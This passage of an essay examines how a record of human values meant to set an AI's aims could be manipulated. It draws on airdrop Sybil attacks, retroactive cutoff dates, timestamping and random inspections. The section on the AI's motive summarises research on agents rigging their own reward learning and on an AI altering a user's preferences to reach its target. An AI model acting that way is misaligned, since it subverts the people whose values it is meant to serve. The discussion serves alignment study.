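Many farmers multiply their reward by posing as many users, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Hop identified 10,253 of its 43,058 initially eligible addresses as Sybil attackers, according to Beosin (2023), a blockchain security company. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, took its snapshot on February 6, 2023 and began its airdrop in March. The Block reported that more than 1 million wallets had been active on the network for less than two days. The analytics company Nansen, which supplied data for the selection, counted 625,143 eligible addresses, about 28 percent of those that had moved funds to Arbitrum. Sybil groups still took an estimated 21.8 percent of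 the tokens, according to the security researcher X-explore, cited in crypto.news' *Arbitrum airdrop marred by Sybil attacks*. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) reports that more than 30 percent of addresses in some notable airdrops were Sybils. These Sybil figures are rough because they depend on guessing which addresses have the same owner.

Messias and colleagues also measure the share of tokens that recipients sent to an exchange in their first transfer, and they blame farmers for much of this quick selling. But people often sell free tokens whether or not they farmed them, and the comparison between projects doesn't support using this share as a measure of farming. Uniswap's recipients sold 43.69 percent of their tokens this way, although few of them can have joined to qualify for an unannounced giveaway. The figure for Arbitrum, whose giveaway farmers had expected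 for months, was 28.64 percent.

The earlier model can show how much less a retroactive date protects the record when people expect it. Suppose an organiser thinks there is a chance p that the designers will one day announce a retroactive date that falls within the next N months, with each month equally likely. To the organiser, this is a secret date that may never come, so the threshold for a push made now is the earlier one divided by p. For a lasting push with an r of 0.99 and a window of 24 months, the threshold is 112 if p is 1 percent, 4.5 if it is 25 percent and 1.1 if it is 100 percent. A retroactive date that everyone expects therefore protects the record no better than a secret one. For Uniswap's users in 2020, p was low, and the success of that giveaway helped raise it for every project that followed.

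The danger to a value record is probably smaller than airdrops suggest. A blockchain keeps a farmer's transactions forever, so farming has a persistence of 1, and a new address costs almost nothing. Each farmer also collects a personal reward, whereas one person who distorts a value record gains very little. The closest equivalents are planted web pages, which are also cheap and permanent, and drives to recruit people into the group that gets counted. An organiser who wanted to sustain a short-lived opinion for years, on the chance of a future retroactive date, would have to spend much more.

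The designers could avoid the problem by choosing a date before anyone expected a freeze. Yudkowsky published CEV in 2004, and hardly anyone can have been using opinion surveys to try to influence an AI's aims before then. But a date that early would exclude almost everything people have said about AI, including Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans, and whoever set it would have two decades of hindsight.

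### Dates that move

Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 bans imports of human embryonic stem cells, except for research on cell lines created before January 1, 2002. Parliament did not want German demand to cause anyone abroad to destroy embryos. Because the date had already passed, laboratories could not create new lines to sell to German buyers.

Researchers complained that the older lines were few and often contaminated with animal material, and that the rule kept them out of international projects. In April 2008, the Bundestag voted by 346 to 228 to move the date to May 1, 2007. It rejected rival bills to abolish the cutoff or ban the research. The new date was also in the past, so the vote itself gave nobody a reason to create more lines. But a laboratory that had created lines in 2005, when German law excluded them, could now supply them to German researchers. Supporters presented the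 change as a single exception. Opponents replied that a cutoff that had moved once could no longer be trusted. The date had not moved again by 2025.

The European Union has been firmer about its date for deforestation. Under a regulation adopted in 2023, companies may not sell products such as beef, soy, coffee or palm oil in the EU if they come from land deforested after December 31, 2020. The European Commission proposed that date in November 2021. According to the regulation's preamble, a past date avoids giving people a reason to speed up clearing before the law takes effect. A farmer who learned in 2021 that the limit would fall in 2025 would have had four years to clear land. The Accountability Framework initiative, a coalition that advises companies on ethical supply chains, warns against future dates for the same reason.

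Governments had also pledged in 2015, as part of the United Nations' development goals, to halt deforestation by 2020. This made the end of 2020 an obvious choice, which the Commission could defend without explaining why other years would be worse. Even so, the European Parliament argued for the end of 2019. In 2024 and 2025, under pressure from industry and trading partners, the EU twice postponed the date by which companies had to comply, but it kept the same cutoff. The designers of a value record could also keep the two dates separate, so that if an AI project ran late, they could delay using the record without admitting new evidence.

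The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, long refused in most cases to certify plantations that replaced natural forest after November 1994. A policy that took effect in July 2023 moved this cutoff to December 31, 2020. Owners who cleared forest between those dates can now seek certification if they restore land or compensate for the damage. Under the old rule, they had no reason to do either because they would have remained excluded anyway. The change encourages repair, but it also gives anyone clearing forest today reason to think they may become eligible if they wait.

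Demands to move a cutoff date can start within days. By September 19, three days after the UNI giveaway, people who had first used Uniswap in early September were asking for a new snapshot. The forum page *All Uniswap users should Get Airdrop Who ever Traded Before 15 Sep* (2020) links to a thread proposing September 15 as the new date, which drew 231 replies, and to another proposing that the snapshot never change.

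Pressure to move a value record's cutoff date later would grow every year. If the cutoff were in 2019, a growing share of living people would have been children then or not yet born. They could fairly object that others had settled the AI's aims without them, even if applying a rule retroactively were fair in itself. If organisers of campaigns to shift people's values saw a 30 percent chance that the designers would extend the record to include the present, a campaign with permanent effects would be worth running whenever influencing the record was worth more than about 3.3 times the campaign's cost.

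### Choosing a date with hindsight

Someone who sets a cutoff date retroactively can see what people believed in each possible year and choose the year with the most convenient answers. Company executives have done something similar by backdating stock options to days when the share price was low.

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so the option is worth more if the price that day is low. If a share costs $20 on March 1 and $30 on April 1, and the board grants options on April 1 but writes March 1 on the paperwork, the executive starts with a hidden gain of $10 a share. This practice, called backdating, leaves a statistical trace because share prices tend to fall just before the recorded dates and rise just after them.

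*Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern Around Executive Stock Option Grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2007) found this trace in American companies and used a change in the law to test its cause. Before August 29, 2002, executives could often wait until after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant. From that date, they had to report it within two business days. The price pattern became much weaker after the change. It disappeared for grants reported within a day and tended to be stronger the later the report. If executives had merely been good at predicting prices, faster reporting should have made little difference.

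Heron and Lie (2009) later estimated that 23 percent of unscheduled grants at the market price had been backdated or otherwise manipulated before the new rule, and 10 percent after it. Late reports help to explain why the share did not fall to zero, since people who miss the deadline can still use hindsight to choose a date.

Opinion polls offer the same kind of choice. Gallup has regularly asked Americans whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages.

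| Gallup poll | Should be valid | Should not be valid |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | 44% | 53% |
| May 2011 | 53% | 45% |

Suppose an AI takes its position on same-sex marriage from the majority in the record. Someone setting the cutoff date who opposes it can choose 2010, someone who supports it can choose 2011, and both can cite a real survey by a respected pollster. Some of the nine-point swing between those years was probably chance, because each poll had a margin of error of about four points and support slipped back to 50 percent in 2012. But support also rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015, so someone with a longer period to choose from could have found a large majority for either side.

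Using a single date for every question limits how much a date-setter can gain from chance variation. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 24 months gained a date-setter almost four points on one question. A date-setter who cared equally about ten unrelated questions would gain only about 1.2 points per question, because a month that favours one will often be unfavourable for another. A single date helps much less against trends, since attitudes to related matters such as marriage, adoption and divorce may all move in the same direction for decades.

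If the cutoff were drawn by lottery from past years, whoever sets the date would no longer pick the final year but could still decide which years to include. None of Gallup's polls from 1996 to 2010 found majority support for same-sex marriage, so a draw limited to those years would always pick a year without majority support. The designers could average all the years instead, but their choice of first and last year would still affect the result.

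The option-reporting rule suggests a more effective limit, a short maximum gap between the cutoff date and its announcement. If the designers had to announce the date within a month, the date-setter would have only a month of opinions to choose from, but could still wait for a favourable shift and then announce quickly. A short gap also puts the date in a period when organisers already expect a freeze. To avoid these organisers' campaigns, the designers have to set an earlier date, and every extra year gives the date-setter more opinions to choose from. An obvious date such as the EU's is the best compromise, provided that people considered it obvious before anyone looked at the answers.

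### Taking away the AI's motive

Researchers have studied retroactive cutoff dates mainly as protection against the AI itself. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an AI agent that has to learn its goal while already acting on it. The paper compares the agent to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Becoming a banker earns 10 points if the child's goal is banking, and becoming a doctor earns 1 point if the goal is medicine. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can get the higher-scoring goal by asking the mother. The paper calls such a learning process riggable.

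A process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can only reveal a goal that the world has already settled. In slightly simplified notation, this means that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Here R is a possible goal, h is everything the agent has done and seen, and μ is one way the world might be. The sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's experience affects only the last term, its estimate of which world it lives in, and not which goal belongs to which world.

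The paper also defines a weaker property. A process is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the goal it should expect on average. The agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes to give itself an easier goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. If it swaps the two goals before the toss, each goal remains equally likely, but the agent will be trying to lose, which is much easier.

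Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the effect of a past date with a message in an envelope. If an agent has to pursue whatever goal someone wrote there an hour ago, it cannot influence that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. A third version uses what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent cannot influence this goal either, but it would have to work out what would have happened in its absence.

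The team tested the idea with a simple simulated agent on a grid of twelve squares, with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other and a parent at each end. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent knew it. The ordinary agent avoided them so that its goal officially remained undecided, and went for the money. It valued this plan at 4.9 points, but the plan scored −0.1 by the correct goal. An agent whose goal was whatever the mother would have said under a fixed plan went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The experiment illustrates the mathematics and does not show how a modern AI system would behave.

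This protection also prevents people from correcting the agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so people would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. The designers of a value record would have to get the date, the membership and the rule for combining answers right the first time. The envelope also doesn't protect against people who already knew an hour ago that it would matter.

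Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that an AI with a fixed target may still have reasons to change people. They compare eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences can change. If R₀ stands for the person's preferences at the start, Rₜ for those at time t and xₜ for what happens then, two of the definitions are, in simplified form:

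- Real-time reward: maximise Σ Rₜ(xₜ), so that the person judges each moment by the preferences they hold at that moment.
- Initial reward: maximise Σ R₀(xₜ), so that the original preferences judge everything.

Initial reward is the closest to a frozen record. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea and rates the first step at −100, but once converted he rates each further step at +100. An AI that maximises real-time reward will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, while one that maximises initial reward will leave him alone.

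But if somebody turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist before the start, the AI that follows his initial preferences will keep him one. If he recovers by chance, the AI will convert him again. A freeze would similarly entrench any lasting manipulation that organisers completed before the cutoff date.

In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step scores −10 points by his new standards. Carroll and colleagues add that such examples can be made as bad as one likes. The AI has no incentive to change its target, but it still changes Derek because that is how it reaches the target.

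The other definitions all have problems too. One uses the preferences people would have developed without the AI, which rules out the AI helping them develop better ones. Another, which the team proposes, allows the AI to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, whatever preferences they could come to hold. In Bob's case, this means the AI must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definition of the best behaviour when preferences change, although people often help one another acceptably without one.

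### Questions the past did not face

Old records contain few views about new technologies, and some of those views are naive. In 1969, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing babies by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would be against God's will. The first such baby was born in England in July 1978, and within weeks a Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans approved of IVF. An AI that had taken its aims from the 1969 record might have withheld a treatment that most Americans came to support. Later technologies, such as genetically enhancing children or copying human minds into computers, could make a record from the 2020s look just as dated.

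A date-setter cannot fix this by asking better questions, because a retroactive date limits the designers to evidence that people have already left. People gave much of that evidence for other purposes, which raises a separate problem of consent.

Defenders of an old date can answer that the AI should learn general values from the record and ignore the opinions it contains about particular inventions. The Americans of 1969 also cared about having children and relieving unhappiness, and an AI that knew how IVF would turn out could have predicted that many would come to accept it. CEV is similar in that it is based on what people would want if they knew more. But those Americans also had religious objections, and the poll does not show which of these values they would have put first. The less information the record contains about a question, the more the answer depends on how the AI or its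 designers interpret the record.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers the same difficulty for an AI that gives personal advice. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold users to the values they began with, or "chase the horizon" and follow every change. Lang prefers that it reason with its users. It would accept a change of values that had a good explanation, such as a life-changing experience. Otherwise it would ask whether they had really changed their mind or were only giving in to weakness. This method depends on users being able to answer, which the people in a value record can't do. The AI would have to question people alive now, whom it may already have influenced, and their answers would be new evidence that the freeze was supposed to exclude.

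The designers could also keep the old date for familiar questions and set a later one for questions that arose after it. This would keep recent campaigns about religion or family life out of the record while giving people time to understand mind copying before their views on it were recorded. But campaign organisers would anticipate the later date, and the record is easiest to manipulate on questions with little documentation. Someone would also have to decide which questions were new. A movement that had lost on abortion under the old date could argue that artificial wombs had made it a new question.

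## Sealed archives

A retroactive date stops people from campaigning before the cutoff, but it doesn't stop them from forging evidence afterwards. A movement that learns in 2027 that the record closed in 2019 can still produce letters, sermons and survey files dated 2019. If the designers have already sealed the archive, anyone can detect such additions and any changes to the documents already in it. The seal doesn't help with earlier distortion, and it can't show that the archive is complete.

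### Sealing a million documents

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to alter without leaving marks. Altering a digital file leaves no such marks. A scientist could deposit a copy of each file with a trusted service, but the service could read the files, lose them or agree to lie about their dates.

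In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, the scientist sends the service only a hash, the kind of short code a date-setter would use to commit to a secret date. The service issues a certificate that also contains information from the previous customer's certificate. To insert a new document into last year's sequence, a dishonest service would have to alter certificates that other customers already hold.

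A year later, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, showed how to cover a huge number of documents with one published code, using a hash tree. For a value record, the procedure would be:

1. Hash every document.
2. Join the codes in pairs and hash each pair. Repeat this with the results until only one code, called the root, remains.
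3. Publish the root where nobody can quietly change it, such as in a newspaper that libraries keep.
4. Store with each document the codes that were joined to its own on the way to the root, and note the order.
5. To check a document later, hash it, combine the result with the stored codes, and compare the answer with the published root.

With four documents, A to D, checking A requires the code for B and the joint code for C and D. With a million documents, each check needs only 20 codes. If someone has changed a comma in A, the calculation gives a different root.

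According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these time-stamping ideas since 1995, and its codes appear in the New York Times.

A seal can become insecure if mathematicians find a way to make two documents with the same code. Bayer and colleagues propose stamping each document again, together with its old certificate, using a stronger method before the old one fails. They recognised that the 1991 paper was mistaken in proposing to restamp the certificate alone. A value record might need several renewals over the decades. If an AI secretly learned to break the hash function, people would not know that a renewal was due.

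### What a timestamp proves

In May 2017, the programmer Peter Todd and his collaborators timestamped about 750 million files held by the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. As Todd explains in *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction*, they combined the files' codes into one tree and put its root in Bitcoin's public ledger. The Archive did not object, but the project was not official.

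Todd illustrates the danger by jokingly claiming to be Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unknown inventor. With the help of an Archive employee, he could insert a forged early draft of Bitcoin's founding paper and give it an old date. A forgery inserted after the 2017 stamp would stand out because it would lack the proof that the files around it have. But someone who had known in 2008 that Bitcoin was coming could have forged papers then and obtained genuine timestamps. A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain time, not that the file is authentic or that nobody wrote it to influence a later reader.

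The project also shows how hard it is to be complete. Todd at first accidentally left out an entire year of files, and some other files lacked the date field he used to find them. The stamps covered bulk files of web pages, not individual pages, and outsiders could not obtain many of those files to check them.

The hash function was another weakness. The strongest codes the Archive supplied used SHA-1, for which researchers had already produced two files with the same code. Todd considers this harmless for timestamping, since a forger would have to make both files at the same time. The flaw would matter for a value record, because a contributor could prepare two versions of a document, submit the mild one before the archive is sealed and swap in the other later.

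Someone also has to keep the proofs. In an undated exchange on Mastodon, a user called verpcr noted that the page for looking up the 2017 stamps had been down for more than five years. Todd replied that he had made no progress in getting the Archive to adopt the system.

Haber and Stornetta also describe a way to detect deletions. A company could list the codes of all the documents it creates each day and timestamp the list. If a document later went missing, its code would still be on the list with no document to match it. This works only for documents that someone listed. If a compiler left out every letter from one region before the archive was sealed, the codes would still match the remaining documents.

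### Forged farm work

The US Immigration Reform and Control Act, which became law on November 6, 1986, was a large test of a retroactive date without a sealed archive. One part offered legal status to immigrants who had done at least 90 days of farm work in the United States between May 1, 1985 and May 1, 1986. Because that period had ended six months earlier, nobody could still qualify by taking a farm job, but people could buy a letter from a farmer falsely stating that they had done the work.

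Forgers charged $200 to $800 for a form attesting to the 90 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INS Probes Fake Papers*. One labor contractor pleaded guilty to supplying about 1,000 false affidavits for up to $1,300 each, the newspaper reported in *Fraud Charged as Disputed Amnesty Program Closes*.

The government had expected about 250,000 applications and received 1.3 million. A spokesman for the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) said it suspected fraud in almost a third of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INS, Suspecting a Huge Fraud, to Review 1,000 Amnesty Bids*. Officials and immigration experts estimated that 250,000 to 650,000 applications, or 19 to 50 percent, were fraudulent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Falsified Alien Forms Held in Thousands*. Time's *Aliens* estimated the share at half or more, because only about 600,000 foreigners came to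 do farm work in a normal year. The INS admitted that it lacked the staff and money to prosecute individual applicants, so thousands of people with false papers were about to become permanent residents.

Because the cutoff date was retroactive, people could no longer change their conduct to qualify, but they could still forge evidence of it. Officials said that fraud increased sharply as the application deadline approached, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INS Plan Aims at Fraud in Farm-Worker Amnesty*. The deadline mattered to forgers because the government was still accepting evidence about the past. The designers of a value record would therefore have to seal the evidence before announcing the cutoff date. Inviting people to send in old letters and diaries after the announcement would repeat Congress's mistake.

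Haber and Stornetta call documents "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody has a reason to alter them until long after their creation. Farm payrolls in 1985 largely fitted that description. If growers had timestamped them every week, a false affidavit written in 1988 would have had no matching entry, but a worker paid in cash would have had no entry either. A strict seal on a value record would similarly exclude a genuine diary found a year later, and would most harm people who leave few documents.

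Organisers would do most of the forging and other manipulation of a value record. They could now use AI to write thousands of plausible diaries for far less than the cost of 1,000 affidavits at $1,300 each.

### Problems with web archives

Web archives are an obvious source for a retroactive record because they hold dated copies of pages that people wrote for other reasons. The best known is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Lawyers use its copies in court, and Wikipedia editors cite them.

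Outsiders can sometimes change what an archived page shows. *Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) demonstrated this on a 2011 copy of the Reuters home page, and the Internet Archive responded with fixes. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) found that every archive investigated had weaknesses that let website owners control what was recorded or later displayed. TU Braunschweig's *Memories at risk* (2025) reports that, of eight archives including the Wayback Machine, seven let the researchers change the displayed copies of their own sites afterwards. The archives' stored files stayed the same, so a value record compiled from those files would be safer than one compiled from pages as a browser shows them.

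Outsiders can't reliably detect these changes with ordinary hashing. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 14 months, and 88.45 percent of the pages produced more than one hash. Archives add banners to pages, rewrite links and fetch images saved on different days, so a page's hash can change without tampering. The designers should therefore hash the raw text as they collect it and store the hashes outside the archive. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) recommends independent storage because anyone who breaks into an archive could also alter the hashes kept there.

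An archive's own operator may alter its records. In January 2026, archive.today, a service unrelated to the Internet Archive, began flooding a small blog with traffic to knock it offline. Wikipedia editors then found altered pages in its collection. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports evidence suggesting that the operator changed them to discredit the blogger. The editors agreed to stop using the service, which English Wikipedia had cited almost 700,000 times, according to Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (2026). They found the changes without a seal, but they were already investigating the operator. A few altered pages in a large record of human values might not attract that scrutiny.

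An archive can also vanish or lose access to its sources. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) grew out of the same 14-month study, in which all the sampled pages from some archives became unavailable. News publishers have been shutting out the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will collect their articles from it. The New York Times confirmed that it was blocking the Archive's crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, and added one of them to its public list of barred programs at the end of 2025, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported in January that The Guardian, the Financial Times and many Gannett newspapers also block or limit access. By May, Nieman Lab had counted more than 340 local news outlets limiting access.

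The publishers acted out of fear of copying, but none could name an AI company that had taken its articles through the Wayback Machine, a Nieman Lab reporter said in an interview quoted in the Internet Archive's *FAQ*. The same page cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. An Internet Archive analysis found that the Wayback Machine had preserved only about 15 percent of the pages that vanished from Pew's wider sample.

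Which sources are missing from a value record may matter more than how much is missing. An archive without local newspapers lacks letters from people who seldom publish anything else. Propaganda sites such as the Pravda network, however, have an incentive to let crawlers in. As professional publishers withdraw, the share of planted text in the archive can grow even if nobody plants more of it, and sealing the archive would preserve that bias.

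### Text from before chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and fluent machine writing soon became easy to produce. Earlier text is largely free of it, though some people were already publishing the output of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, in 2020. Researchers compare this earlier text to low-background steel, which was made before nuclear tests put radioactive dust into the air and is useful for sensitive radiation detectors.

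A date printed on a page is weak evidence that the page is that old. A seal made in 2026 proves only that a text existed by 2026, so it can't distinguish a real 2021 essay from a recent imitation, and each year of delay gives forgers more time. Todd's stamps are more useful because they cover bulk web files that existed in 2017. The forum post *timestamping through the Singularity* suggests doing the same for large collections of data already online, so that people can later prove they existed.

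Old web text represents some groups more than others. About half of all websites are in English, which fewer than one in five people speak. Roughly a third of the world's people were still offline in 2022, and in surveys of Wikipedia's editors, the great majority have been men. Older books are even more selective, because their authors had to be literate and find a publisher. An AI that counted documents would give a prolific columnist more weight than many people who publish little or nothing.

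Several teams have trained language models only on old text, which gives some idea of what an AI could learn from a sealed archive. In 2025 Hayk Grigorian, an American student, built TimeCapsuleLLM from texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. When he prompted it with the year 1834, it wrote about protests in London and mentioned Lord Palmerston, then the foreign secretary. Grigorian checked and found that there had been protests that year. This is striking recall for a small model, but recalling an event reveals little about what Londoners valued.

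Later in 2025, researchers in Zurich and Cologne presented Ranke-4B, a family of larger models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The 1913 version cannot identify Adolf Hitler. The developers warn against mistaking the models' output for public opinion, because it reflects published text, which leans toward educated people and dominant opinions.

Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931. They reported that an earlier version contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, so later material must have passed through their filters. If a few misdated documents can give a model knowledge of the New Deal, they could also give it later attitudes, which would be much harder to notice.

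These models have recovered facts and the style of their period. Researchers could use opinion polls to test whether the models can also recover the values of a whole population. Gallup began regular polling in 1935, so researchers could ask the 1939 and 1946 versions of Ranke-4B the questions that Americans answered in those years. A close match would make old text a more credible substitute for surveys, at least for the groups that wrote most of it.

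### Keeping the whole history

Designers could seal the whole dated history, month by month, without yet choosing a cutoff date. A later reader, human or AI, could then look for sudden shifts that suggest manipulation. Some would be obvious. For example, a reader would not mistake the sudden flood of Pravda pages into Common Crawl for a change in what people value.

Survey answers are harder to judge. Suppose each month's figure comes from 2,170 interviews, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's survey spread over two years. On an evenly divided question, the difference between two neighbouring months has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone. An eight-point jump would stand out because it is more than five times that. With only 232 interviews a month, the size of Anthropic's Alaska sample, the standard error is 4.6 points, and the same jump could easily be chance.

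The reader would also be checking many questions at once. A survey with 240 questions over 24 months contains 5,520 month-to-month changes. If the reader investigated every change of more than about three points, they would get about 276 false alarms by chance. Raising the limit to six points would cut the expected number to less than one, but the reader would then miss most campaigns that shifted answers by four points.

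Slow campaigns are harder to catch. An organiser who shifts opinion by a third of a point every month moves it eight points in two years without producing a suspicious jump. The reader would see a steady trend, much like the growth in American support for same-sex marriage, and couldn't tell from a longer history whether people were deceived or persuaded. Unknown cutoff dates also fail to deter this kind of lasting manipulation.

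Whether a jump in support lasts is often more informative than its size. If support rises by eight points in March and falls back by June, the cause was probably temporary. To see this, the designers would need to keep collecting evidence for some months after the cutoff and use it only to judge the earlier figures. If a powerful AI were already active in those months, it could influence that judgement by changing how long the new opinion lasted.

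Rivals could exploit the search for manipulation too. Suppose the reader cancels every jump above six points, and a movement's support has risen by a genuine four. Its opponents could secretly pay for a crude campaign on its behalf that adds another four points. The reader would then cancel all eight, including the genuine gain. Giving suspicious months less weight would do less damage than cancelling the jump, but it would also leave more of the effect of real manipulation in the record.

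Someone must also decide what counts as suspicious. A reader who makes that rule after seeing the history has as much freedom as someone who picks the cutoff date in hindsight, and can dismiss one side's gains as an organised campaign while accepting the other's as a real change in values. Publishing the rule when the archive is sealed removes that freedom but tells campaign organisers which limits to stay under. On balance, it seems better to seal the whole history and fix the cutoff rule at the same time. Later readers could then use the months outside the chosen period to check for forgery and measure how unusual that period was, but they couldn't choose a different one.

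## Surprise sampling of people's values

Under surprise sampling, surveyors measure people's values repeatedly at unannounced times, and every round counts toward the record. The times are kept secret because organisers who knew them in advance could distort every figure, even in a sealed history. Surprise sampling keeps the timing of each round secret only until the interviews begin, whereas a hidden cutoff date lets surveyors collect evidence openly all the time and keeps secret only how much of it will count.

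The main advantage of surprise sampling is that it takes fewer surveys to deter manipulation. Suppose the record is the average of four surveys spread over 24 months. If the dates are public, an organiser can time a campaign to each survey, even if its effect fades within the month. A campaign that would be worth B if it shifted the whole record is worth B/4 when it shifts one survey, so it is worth running if B is more than four times its cost. If the four months are secret and every month is equally likely, a campaign has a 1 in 6 chance of coinciding with a survey. Its average return falls to B/24, so B has to exceed 24 times the cost. Averaging 24 monthly surveys with public dates gives the same threshold but takes six times as many surveys.

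Surprise surveys have less of an advantage when manipulation lasts longer. With a persistence of 0.9, the threshold is 2.0 for published surveys six months apart and 2.6 for surprise surveys. With a persistence of 0.99, it is about 1.1 for both.

The public can also count past surveys and work out how many are left. Giving every month the same chance of a survey prevents this. But the number of surveys then varies, and an organiser who has seen only one by month 20 knows that the next will carry a lot of weight.

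### When random timing is worth having

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) shows when a regulator should inspect a firm at fixed intervals and when at random. In the model, the firm's quality is either high or low and changes unpredictably, though effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high, and an inspection reveals its actual quality. The regulator pays for each inspection and wants both to learn the firm's quality and to keep the firm making an effort.

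If the regulator's main aim is to learn about the firm, inspections at fixed intervals are best. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality, so a second visit the next day would be a waste. Its uncertainty then grows, and it should wait until resolving that uncertainty is worth another inspection. With random timing, some inspections happen when little can have changed.

If a regulator mainly wants firms to make an effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at any time. A firm can relax after a scheduled visit because it knows the next one is far off. With a constant chance, a visit is always equally likely to come soon, and the regulator doesn't pay for more deterrence at one time than at another.

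When both aims matter, the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, a firm is exempt for a fixed period. The regulator then inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, with a constant chance of inspection. Varas and colleagues compare this with teaching, where teachers tend to use surprise quizzes when students could cram at short notice to little benefit, and scheduled exams when the subject takes sustained study. Temporary manipulation of opinion is like cramming, since it is easy to arrange just before a survey, and a lasting change of opinion is like sustained study.

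A value record is meant to provide information, which favours fixed survey dates, but its designers also want organisers to hold back, which favours random ones. If surveys come exactly every three months, the latest one is a month and a half old on average, compared with three months if they come at random with the same average frequency, because most days then fall in long gaps. This difference hardly matters for a record that averages two years of surveys, but it would matter if the aim were to capture people's values just before superintelligence arrives.

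If each sample were followed by two months without sampling, and then by a constant chance of sampling with an average wait of one more month, the average age of the latest sample would fall to about 1.7 months. But organisers trying to distort the results would know that nobody was measuring during those two months. If the distortion was short-lived, they could campaign only in the remaining third of the time, which would cut their costs by about two-thirds.

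The best timing also depends on what effort achieves. A worker may be tempted to shirk on a project that an inspector can end after finding evidence of past shirking. If the job is to produce a breakthrough that completes the project, such as an invention, shirking prolongs the project, so the worker will probably still be there when a scheduled inspection arrives. Fixed dates then deter shirking at the lowest cost. If the job is to prevent a breakdown, such as the collapse of a bank, a shirker has little reason to fear a distant inspection because the shirking may well cause the collapse first. Random inspections deter better in this case because some come early. If shirking doesn't change the chance of a breakthrough or a breakdown, and inspections never miss the evidence, fixed and random dates work equally well.

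Keeping a record of people's values seems more like the second kind of job, since the aim is to keep opinion from being distorted and there is no breakthrough to reach. The resemblance is weak, though, because a distorted opinion doesn't usually end the project before the next survey. A better argument for random timing is that surveyors can't find evidence of past conduct the way this inspector can. If an attempt to sway opinion has worn off by the time they call, it won't show in the answers.

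### Fish sellers who learned the inspectors' habits

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September while it breeds. In 2015 the national fisheries service let two economists decide when its officials would inspect street markets during the ban. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes the experiment, which covered 106 groups of stallholders, each of which moved between several markets during the week. Officials inspected 83 of the groups, 39 on a fixed schedule (Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, for example) and 44 on days that varied from week to week. The researchers also varied whether the officials came once a week or more often. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

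Because sellers were unlikely to admit breaking the law, the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers, who made about 900 visits to stalls and tried to buy hake. Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling it by 19 percentage points relative to markets without inspections. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.036). When inspections were predictable, sellers seem to have stopped offering hake at the market that officials visited and kept selling it at the others.

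More frequent inspections did no better and possibly worse. Weekly visits cut sales by 16 points and more frequent ones by 7, though this gap could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain it with a model of learning. Let v be the gain from selling hake, F the fine, p the seller's estimate of the chance of an inspection, and g the chance that a seller who hides the fish will escape the fine. Hiding costs h. The two ways of selling are then worth

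- v − pF if the seller displays the fish
- v − p(1 − g)F − h if the seller hides it.

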